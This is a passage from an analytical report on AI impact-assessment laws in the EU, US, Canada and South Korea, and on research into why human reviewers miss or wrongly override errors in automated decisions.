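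The GDPR may change before the FRIA duty begins. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on simplifying the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. The Commission had proposed a narrower definition, which ECNL warned companies could use to claim they were not profiling anyone and so escape parts of the AI Act. Member states still have to negotiate with the Parliament.

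### Rules outside the EU

| Rule | Who must assess | Who sees the result | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, credit scorers, life and health insurers | The regulator; a public summary if the deployer is a public body | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Federal departments | The public | Amended June 2025 |
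| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, for "high-impact" AI | Reviewers inside the agency; the public sees a list of uses | Practices due by April 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses offering "high-impact" AI, which need only make an effort | No general duty to publish | In force since January 2026 |

Canada's directive, the one with the scored questionnaire, binds only the federal government, which also enforces it.

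The White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memo, an AI use is high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment that covers its purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and an official must accept the risk. The agency must also train operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. If a system cannot meet these conditions, the agency must switch it off unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

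The classification depends heavily on the words "principal basis". If the benefits office were a US federal agency, it could argue that its caseworkers decide on refusals and the model only points them to a file. That argument would be weak for the hold on payments, which rests on the score alone, but the agency makes the classification itself.

South Korea's law has applied since 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that offer high-impact AI to manage risks and provide human oversight, but only asks them to make an effort to assess its impact. Public bodies are supposed to favour products that have had an impact assessment. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

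Colorado's 2024 act went further. It was written to require private deployers, including employers, to assess their high-risk systems every year. Legislators then postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite it.

### What employers did in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires much less than a FRIA. An employer that uses software to score or rank candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not forbid the use of a tool with a low one.

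For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices that job applicants should be able to find. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some will not have used such software. The city's rules also cover a tool only if it outweighs or overrules the other grounds for a decision, and an employer can conclude privately that its tool does neither. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has no tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". I consider it a worse finding than a low compliance rate, because it means nobody can work out the rate.

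In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases are unproven, but the gap suggests that the department was not looking very hard. It relied largely on complaints, and rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them.

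Publishing can also cost an employer more than not publishing, because a low ratio on a public website is useful evidence for an applicant who wants to sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation, although each day counts as a separate violation.

### What US agencies did, and Mobile Fortify

Federal agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and mark the high-impact ones. A chief AI officer who waives a safeguard must find in writing that applying it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer reports the waiver to the budget office, and the agency publishes a summary. These rules produce more documentation than New York's do. But agencies write the entries themselves, and a count of waivers would miss any system that an agency had wrongly classified as low-impact.

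An agency's published inventory can show that a system went into use before its impact assessment was finished. Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration officers use to photograph a person's face and search for a match in government databases. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory, published in January 2026, listed the app as high-impact and in use since May 2025. WIRED reported at the time that the entry from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) described the impact assessment as still to be completed, some eight months after officers began using the app.

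M-25-21 was issued a month before that use began, and it requires agencies to complete the assessment before deployment. ICE has a technical defence, because the memorandum also gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document that they followed the required practices, but that defence is weak for a new system. A transition period makes sense for software that an agency has run for years and would otherwise have to switch off. For a new app, the assessment can change whether and how officers use it only if it is done before they have the app on their phones.

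### Do firms reshape the duty to suit themselves?

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, predicted this kind of problem in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). A regulator does not know how a firm's system works or what alternatives the firm considered, so any assessment law has to leave much to the firm's discretion and good faith. Selbst argues that the firm will fit the duty to its existing goals, chiefly profit and avoiding liability. Its legal or compliance department turns an open question such as "whom could this hurt?" into a procedure, and over time the firm comes to treat following the procedure as answering the question.

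The evidence fits this fairly well. One example is the data scientists who filled in their assessments only to satisfy clients. New York employers use the discretion that the city's definition gives them. Public agencies such as ICE also have their own priorities, so the same result can occur without a profit motive.

Selbst thinks such laws can still be useful. Making firms think about harm early is the aim most likely to fail, at least at first, but assessments also produce documents. Regulators can learn from these what firms test for and what they overlook, even if many firms comply badly. Journalists were able to report on Mobile Fortify's missing assessment because the department had to publish an inventory. The Canadian immigration lawyer who reads the government's assessments for clients also benefits from this kind of disclosure. In court, records can show that an organisation knew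 of a danger or never looked for one.

I find this reply convincing only where the record exists and outsiders can get it. The prospect of a lawsuit gives an organisation a reason to write blandly. A bank's FRIA will go to the regulator, but the Act does not require the bank to publish it. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask the regulator for it, but a journalist has no such right under the Act.

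The Act partly addresses the problem that the students in New York could not solve. A provider whose system falls within a high-risk use may decide that the system poses no significant risk, but it must then register that decision in a public database. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty, but lawmakers kept it. According to EDRi, though, the July amendment removed the provider's reasons and countries of sale from the public entry, so the entry will show that a provider exempted itself but not why.

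## Why do people miss the errors of a system they are watching?

The AI Act calls for overseers to notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. Psychologists have studied how well people do such work since the 1940s, first with radar operators and later with pilots, airport screeners and doctors. They have found several separate reasons why competent, well-meaning people let errors through. These reasons are easy to confuse because they all lead to a wrong output that nobody stopped.

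### Failing to notice and failing to object

In the benefits office, the team leader reads the files that the model has selected for checking and cancels the selections that look wrong. Wrong selections look more doubtful on average, but some look normal, and some correct ones look odd. She therefore has to decide how doubtful a selection must look before she cancels it.

Signal detection theory describes her performance with two numbers. Her sensitivity, written d′, measures how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. It is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and correct outputs make on her, divided by the standard deviation of those impressions. Her criterion is the level of doubt at which she objects. To estimate them, a researcher needs her hit rate (the share of wrong outputs she objects to) and her false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs she objects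 to). Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose that in January she cancels 69% of the wrong selections and 31% of the correct ones. The z-values are about 0.5 and −0.5, so d′ is about 1. In June she cancels 31% of the wrong selections and 7% of the correct ones. The z-values are about −0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is still about 1. She can tell wrong selections from correct ones as well as she could in January, but she catches less than half as many errors because she has become more reluctant to object.

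According to the EDPS, operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to be right. A manager who counted only the errors an operator caught might send her on a course in spotting errors, which would not help if she was afraid of being blamed. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) criticises much of the research on attention for also relying on detection rates alone.

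### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by radar. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more and more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

In Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial one step a second and had to report each time it skipped a step. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, it skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, about once in every 100 movements. The National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it completely, but telling participants to be especially alert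 at certain times made no difference. Psychologists call this decline in accuracy the vigilance decrement, and in most later experiments it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement, the tendency of people to report fewer signals the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to 1963, when one pair of researchers concluded that watchers become more cautious about reporting a signal and another pair concluded that they become less able to detect it. A third team suspected that watchers sometimes stop looking. Someone who daydreams for a minute reports neither real signals nor false ones, so their overall results can look as if they had become both less able to detect signals and more cautious about reporting them.

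The evidence now suggests that a loss of sensitivity does not explain the vigilance decrement, at least in easy tasks. In their editorial *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude that no single theory explains the decrement. They cite a 2026 experiment by McCarley and colleagues in which bias and lapses changed over time but sensitivity did not. They also describe studies where performance declined less in more motivated or interested participants, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention simply runs out.

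These findings come from studies of people monitoring radar, clocks and control rooms. In one study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic control display for two hours and took longer to notice changes as the session went on. In such tasks, the watcher has little else to do and may not be able to go back to a missed signal. The nearest AI equivalent is watching a self-driving car or the activity log of an AI agent.

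The team leader's work differs from a radar operator's because a file stays in front of her until she decides, and she can take a break. But the National Academies also found that people detect fewer signals when the events they must inspect come faster. If the office's software gave her a new file every few seconds, her job would become more like the radar operator's. Even then, a decline of about 10% could not explain why someone misses most of a system's errors.

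### People miss more when errors are rare

In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to say whether one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were more common, participants found a greater share of them and also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if they had become more willing to say yes.

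Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found the same problem in visual search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), they asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a laboratory version of baggage screening. The share of tools that participants missed was several times higher when only 1% of the pictures contained one than when half did. In later experiments with simulated X-ray images of luggage, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the extra misses mainly to people needing stronger evidence before they reported a target. Newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare, so the effect is not limited to students in a laboratory.

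For the same reason, a more reliable system can lead its watcher to miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose the team leader has a d′ of 2, which is fairly good, and reviews 1,000 outputs. She considers a missed error and a wrongly rejected output equally bad, and she sets her criterion so as to make as few mistakes as possible. Signal detection theory then predicts these results:

| Share of outputs that are correct | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
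|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 124 | 76 | 38% | 36 |
| 95% | 50 | 16 | 34 | 68% | 6 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% | Fewer than 1 |

She is equally able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones in every row. But when only one output in 100 is wrong, most of those that look doubtful are correct, so rejecting them would usually be a mistake. If she treated a missed error as ten times worse than a wrong rejection, she would miss only 7% of the 80% system's errors, but still 56% of the 99% system's.

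Applicants are still better off with the more reliable model, because the number of missed errors falls from 76 to 9. But if the office assumes in its impact assessment that she will catch 62% of the new model's errors, as she did with the old one, it will badly underestimate the remaining risk.

The table may even be too optimistic, since it assumes errors stay equally easy to spot. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, people find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as AI systems become more advanced. Developers also tend to fix the obvious errors first. Both trends would make errors rarer and lower the watcher's sensitivity to them.

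Most experiments on rare targets used images, so they apply fairly directly to X-rays and scans. The reasoning behind the table depends only on how often errors occur and how much they stand out. It should therefore also hold for scores and text, though the numbers will differ.

### Relying on the system instead of checking it

People watching a system may also fail to use available evidence of an error. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on this in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency means checking a system less often than its reliability justifies, typically because other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where people do nothing because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias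 in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice or instructions do not prevent them. They attribute both largely to attention, and note that people can look straight at contradictory information without taking it in.

Much of this research took place in flight simulators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, cites error rates of around 55% in studies where pilots could have caught the system's error by checking information in front of them.

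The problem also exists in medicine. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggested rating for each. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. This is good evidence that automation bias affects people reviewing images as well as pilots.

This applies less well to scores. A pilot can usually compare a warning with another instrument. A caseworker who sees only that an applicant scored 87 out of 100 has nothing to compare the score with, and will tend to accept it even if she is willing to check. She can check a text summary against the documents, but this may take as long as writing the summary herself.

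Relying on a system can be sensible. If the model is right in 95% of cases and the team leader in 85%, it makes sense for her to follow it whenever she cannot tell who is right. She becomes complacent when she stops looking at evidence that would have told her. To distinguish the two, an auditor would have to find out whether she opened the bank statements, because sensible reliance and complacency can produce the same rate of agreement with the model.

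### Losing track of what is going on

Someone can be alert and sceptical and still be unable to take over from a system because she no longer knows what is happening. Situation awareness means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives rule-based advice, until the system failed.

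Participants who had left the decisions to the system understood the situation less well and decided more slowly once they had to work without it. Both effects were smaller for those who had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. Gaube and colleagues apply the same idea to AI by making situation awareness a condition for a safe handover.

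Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled such experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the system worked. When it failed, people who had used more automation performed worse and had less situation awareness. The harm was greatest when a system went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. By this logic, software that displays "the declared income does not match the payslip" should leave a caseworker better prepared for its failures than software that recommends refusing the claim.

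The pooled experiments mostly simulated control tasks, in which someone must respond quickly to a failure. A caseworker who has lost track of a file can read it again, so she mainly loses time, unless a deadline forces her to decide without rereading it.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but can automate only what they know how to specify. Operators must handle the cases the designers could not solve, which tend to be the hardest. They must also monitor the automated part for rare faults, which people do badly.

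Operators of an automated system no longer do the ordinary work that taught them their skills, so when the system fails, they must take over an unusual situation while out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant still have skills from before automation, but their successors may never acquire them.

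Automation clearly leaves people with the cases it cannot handle. Whether their skills fade is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the skill, how long people rely on the system and how much practice they still get. The World Economic Forum's article extends the argument to a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and gradually gets worse at noticing what is missing from them. This is plausible, but the article gives no evidence that it has happened.

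### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors who have become used to this help do worse without it.

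Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors had it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the introduction, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

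However, a change in the patients could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. Zhou also points out in a commentary (*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025) that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Doctors at busier centres may have spent less time on each patient.

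On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that unaided performance had fallen and AI made up for part of the loss. The figure could be explained equally well by the later patients having fewer adenomas.

Even if the drop is real, the study is a weak test of Bainbridge's claim about lost practice. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Such skills seem unlikely to fade within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it, which is closer to complacency than to a loss of skill.

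A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of AI-related skill loss among clinicians only in this Polish study. Other studies of colonoscopy have not reproduced the result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, a growth that may be an adenoma, of at least 5 mm:

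| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval includes a modest loss but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because they had well over a year to improve with ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss.

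Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. That difference does not explain the result from a Japanese hospital, where doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI. Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched patients over three years and found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. The study covered a single hospital, and three years again gave doctors time to improve through ordinary learning. In a letter of February 2026, *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team wrote that the studies of deskilling differ too much to support definite conclusions.

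Doctors who have hardly worked without AI for years would be a better test of Bainbridge's argument, and the US Veterans Health Administration may soon have many of them. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the agency's sites that received the software and fell slightly at the others. The agency decided to buy the devices for all its facilities. In a survey of 124 of its doctors, about three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance examinations, which leaves them far less unaided practice than the Polish doctors had. The study did not test how well they would do if the software failed.

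## Do human reviewers improve an AI system's decisions?

A reviewer who catches some of a system's errors may still make its decisions worse overall, because when a system is usually right, reviewers have many more chances to override a correct decision than to fix a wrong one.

### The break-even condition

Take a decision with two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a benefit. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct outputs that they override. With only two outcomes, overriding a wrong output always puts it right and overriding a correct one always spoils it. Review therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions only when

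e × h > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the benefits office now has a model recommend granting or refusing each of its 10,000 applications, and a caseworker reviews every recommendation. The model is wrong 2% of the time. Caseworkers correct 60% of its 200 errors, which fixes 120 decisions, but they also override 5% of its 9,800 correct recommendations, which adds 490 wrong decisions. The total number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 570.

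To break even, the caseworkers could override at most about 1.2% of the correct recommendations, or 120 of them. Correcting all 200 errors would not be enough, because they would still override 490 correct recommendations.

The less accurate the system, the more false overrides the office can afford. If reviewers correct 60% of errors, the limits are as follows:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Highest false-override rate at which review breaks even |
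|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 15% |

The same caseworkers would improve on a model that is wrong 10% of the time, cutting errors from 1,000 to 850. If the office then bought the model that is wrong 2% of the time and kept the same review, wrong decisions would fall to 570. The upgrade would look like a success, even though there would have been only 200 wrong decisions without the review.

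These caseworkers distinguish correct outputs from errors fairly well. Correcting 60% of errors while overriding 5% of correct outputs corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9, close to that of the fairly good team leader in the earlier example. But they object too readily for such an accurate model. If they objected only at the level of doubt that minimises mistakes, signal detection theory predicts that they would correct about 27 errors and add about 13, leaving 186 wrong decisions, only about 14 fewer than the model makes alone.

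Some errors may also do more harm than others. With 120 corrections against 490 false overrides, review is still worthwhile if the average error it corrects would have done more than about four times as much harm as the average error it adds. That could be true if the model's errors are mostly refusals of families who need the money for rent, and the caseworkers' errors are mostly small payments to people who do not qualify. If caseworkers mostly turn correct approvals into refusals, the case for review is even weaker. An office may also want review for reasons outside the formula, such as giving applicants a person they can explain their situation to, and data protection law may require it.

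*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a more general treatment that also covers people who form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. To beat the AI alone, the pair needs people to correct more of the AI's errors than they add, and to beat the person alone, it needs the AI's advice to correct more of the person's errors than it causes. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI can make people intervene less and so remove the corrections the pair depends on. This is a second reason, besides the rarity of errors, why h may fall when an office installs a better model.

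### How many errors do people correct?

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a pupil's exercise in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Reviewing the mark was unusually easy because the teachers also had a checklist of which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the suggested mark was too harsh and should have been 8. For the others, only one was correct, so the mark was too lenient and should have been 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system, and then asked for the teacher's own mark.

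The teachers' marks ended up on average 1.39 points from the fair one when the harsh mark supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away when it supposedly came from an AI. Adjusted for the teachers' background, subject and region, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label, compared with about 14% before adjustment. The label made no significant difference to lenient marks, with gaps of 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI.

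The AI label is only part of the problem. Even with a colleague's harsh mark, the remaining gap was nearly half the original three-point error, although the checklist nearly gave the answer. Since all the teachers saw a suggested mark, the comparison cannot show how much of that gap the suggestion caused. The experiment also used only wrong marks, so it provides evidence about h but not f. A teacher who changed every mark, right or wrong, might have looked like an excellent reviewer.

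In a questionnaire after the marking, the teachers rated the AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes one of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The effect of the label appeared strongest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. Some of these differences are uncertain, but they give a school no reason to rely on its keenest AI users to catch errors.

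Bias is harder to correct than a wrong mark because a reviewer may see nothing wrong in any single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to choose three of five job candidates for interview. Two were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and the fifth was unqualified. Across 1,526 choices, people who had no AI advice or even-handed advice picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate.

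The researchers then added simulated AI recommendations that favoured one group. When a moderately biased version recommended white candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, participants favoured white candidates in 75% of choices. When a severely biased version recommended only white or only non-white candidates for those jobs, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. In some conditions, the recommendations swayed even participants who called them poor.

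The candidates were about equally good, so a participant who used one such recommendation as a tie-breaker did nothing obviously wrong. The result therefore does not prove that people would follow a biased system when another candidate was clearly better. But many real shortlists contain several candidates of similar quality. In one survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review, yet such review offers little protection against this kind of bias.

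People also cannot correct errors that they would have made themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people and an AI answered 1,886 questions on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and spotting deception. The AI was wrong on 31.1% of the questions, but the AI was wrong and the human answer was right on only 8.9% of all the questions. Even if people had known when to ignore the AI, their own answers would have corrected fewer than three in ten of its errors.

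### How often do people spoil correct outputs?

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a good deal of distrust in AI, though people often cite it as evidence of blind trust. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

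About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed its advice as readily as the fair AI's.

But they did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more often than by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the advice. Those with AI earned no more than those without it.

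The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Professionals deciding alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians. The reviewers thus ignored much useful advice and still absorbed some of the bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary for a wider audience, mentions that professionals were equally willing to follow both systems but leaves out how low that willingness was. A reader could easily conclude that the professionals only needed to be more sceptical, which would have led them to reject even more of the fair AI's advice.

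Letting people change a system's output can make them more willing to use it but make the results worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. The students predicted how well other people had done in a maths test, and could take estimates from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave nearly identical estimates, and the students knew both were equally accurate on average.

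When students had to accept an estimate unchanged, they preferred the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them by less when they did. A reviewer who is meant to step in when the system is badly wrong needs to correct large errors more often and by more.

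The break-even formula does not apply directly here because these were estimates on a scale, and a student could improve one without making it exactly right. The students also had little information that the model lacked. A caseworker who can telephone an applicant has a better chance of improving on a model's output.

### Following AI too much and too little

These results can be consistent, because a reviewer can follow a system too often when it is wrong and too seldom when it is right. Becoming more sceptical usually raises both h and f. A caseworker who overrode a random 10% of the office's recommendations would correct 20 of the 200 errors but also override 980 correct recommendations. To do better, the caseworker has to be able to tell which recommendations are more likely to be wrong.

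In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists read them with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each abnormality was, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the consensus of five specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

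Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' judgements 18% closer to the AI's. The estimates improved their performance when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but worsened it when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes: the radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

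The second mistake can make good advice harmful. Suppose a radiologist starts with no opinion either way, sees a shadow on the image and puts the chance of disease at 75%. The AI also says 75%, because of the same shadow. Two independent signs of that strength would justify 90%, but the AI has added no new evidence here, so the radiologist should stay at 75%. Giving the AI too little weight is a milder mistake. In the mathematical model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a person who made only that mistake would still benefit from the advice, though less than they could.

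The clinical history, which the AI never saw, improved the radiologists' readings, and an ideal combination of their judgement with the AI's would have outperformed either alone. But the radiologists combined the two badly, so Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would usually be best to leave a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. When the person and the AI rely on much the same information, and the person fails to allow for this, assistance may not be the best arrangement at any level of AI accuracy.

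Several features of a task seem to predict which way people will err. They tend to follow a system too much when nothing in front of them contradicts it, as with the evenly matched job candidates. They also have trouble when they are worse at the task than the system, because they lack the knowledge to spot its errors. An informative confidence score may help. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people worked with AIs that were each right 66% of the time. The more clearly an AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, the more likely people were to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgement.

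The kind of error also matters. The teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague when the marks were harsh, but not when they were lenient. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. If caseworkers reason the same way, they will correct a model less often when it wrongly refuses benefits than when it wrongly grants them, and the errors they miss will be the ones that hurt applicants most. So far this is an extrapolation from one exercise in Greek schools.

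People follow a system too little when they have their own preferences or believe they can judge something the system cannot. The hiring and banking professionals partly overrode the fair AI in favour of the kinds of applicant they already liked. In interviews, some said they could judge a candidate's "soft" qualities better. That belief may be justified when a reviewer has met the candidate, but in this experiment the professionals saw only the information the AI had.

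Financial incentives had surprisingly little effect in these studies. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference. The hiring and banking professionals rejected good advice even though they lost money by doing so. A bonus can make people try harder, but it does not help them identify which outputs are wrong. Incentives at work also include blame and loyalty, which may matter more. The professionals said in interviews that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so an employer that rewards speed or low costs cannot count on its reviewers to resist a system that delivers both.

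### What the pooled experiments show

A person reviewing an AI's output may make better decisions than a person working alone but worse ones than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as a standardised difference, g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

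The second result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
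| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

In the hotel task, people introduced four more errors per hundred reviews than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the bird-watchers' greater skill also helped them judge when the AI was wrong. If so, the case for human review weakens as AI systems become better at a task than the people who check them.

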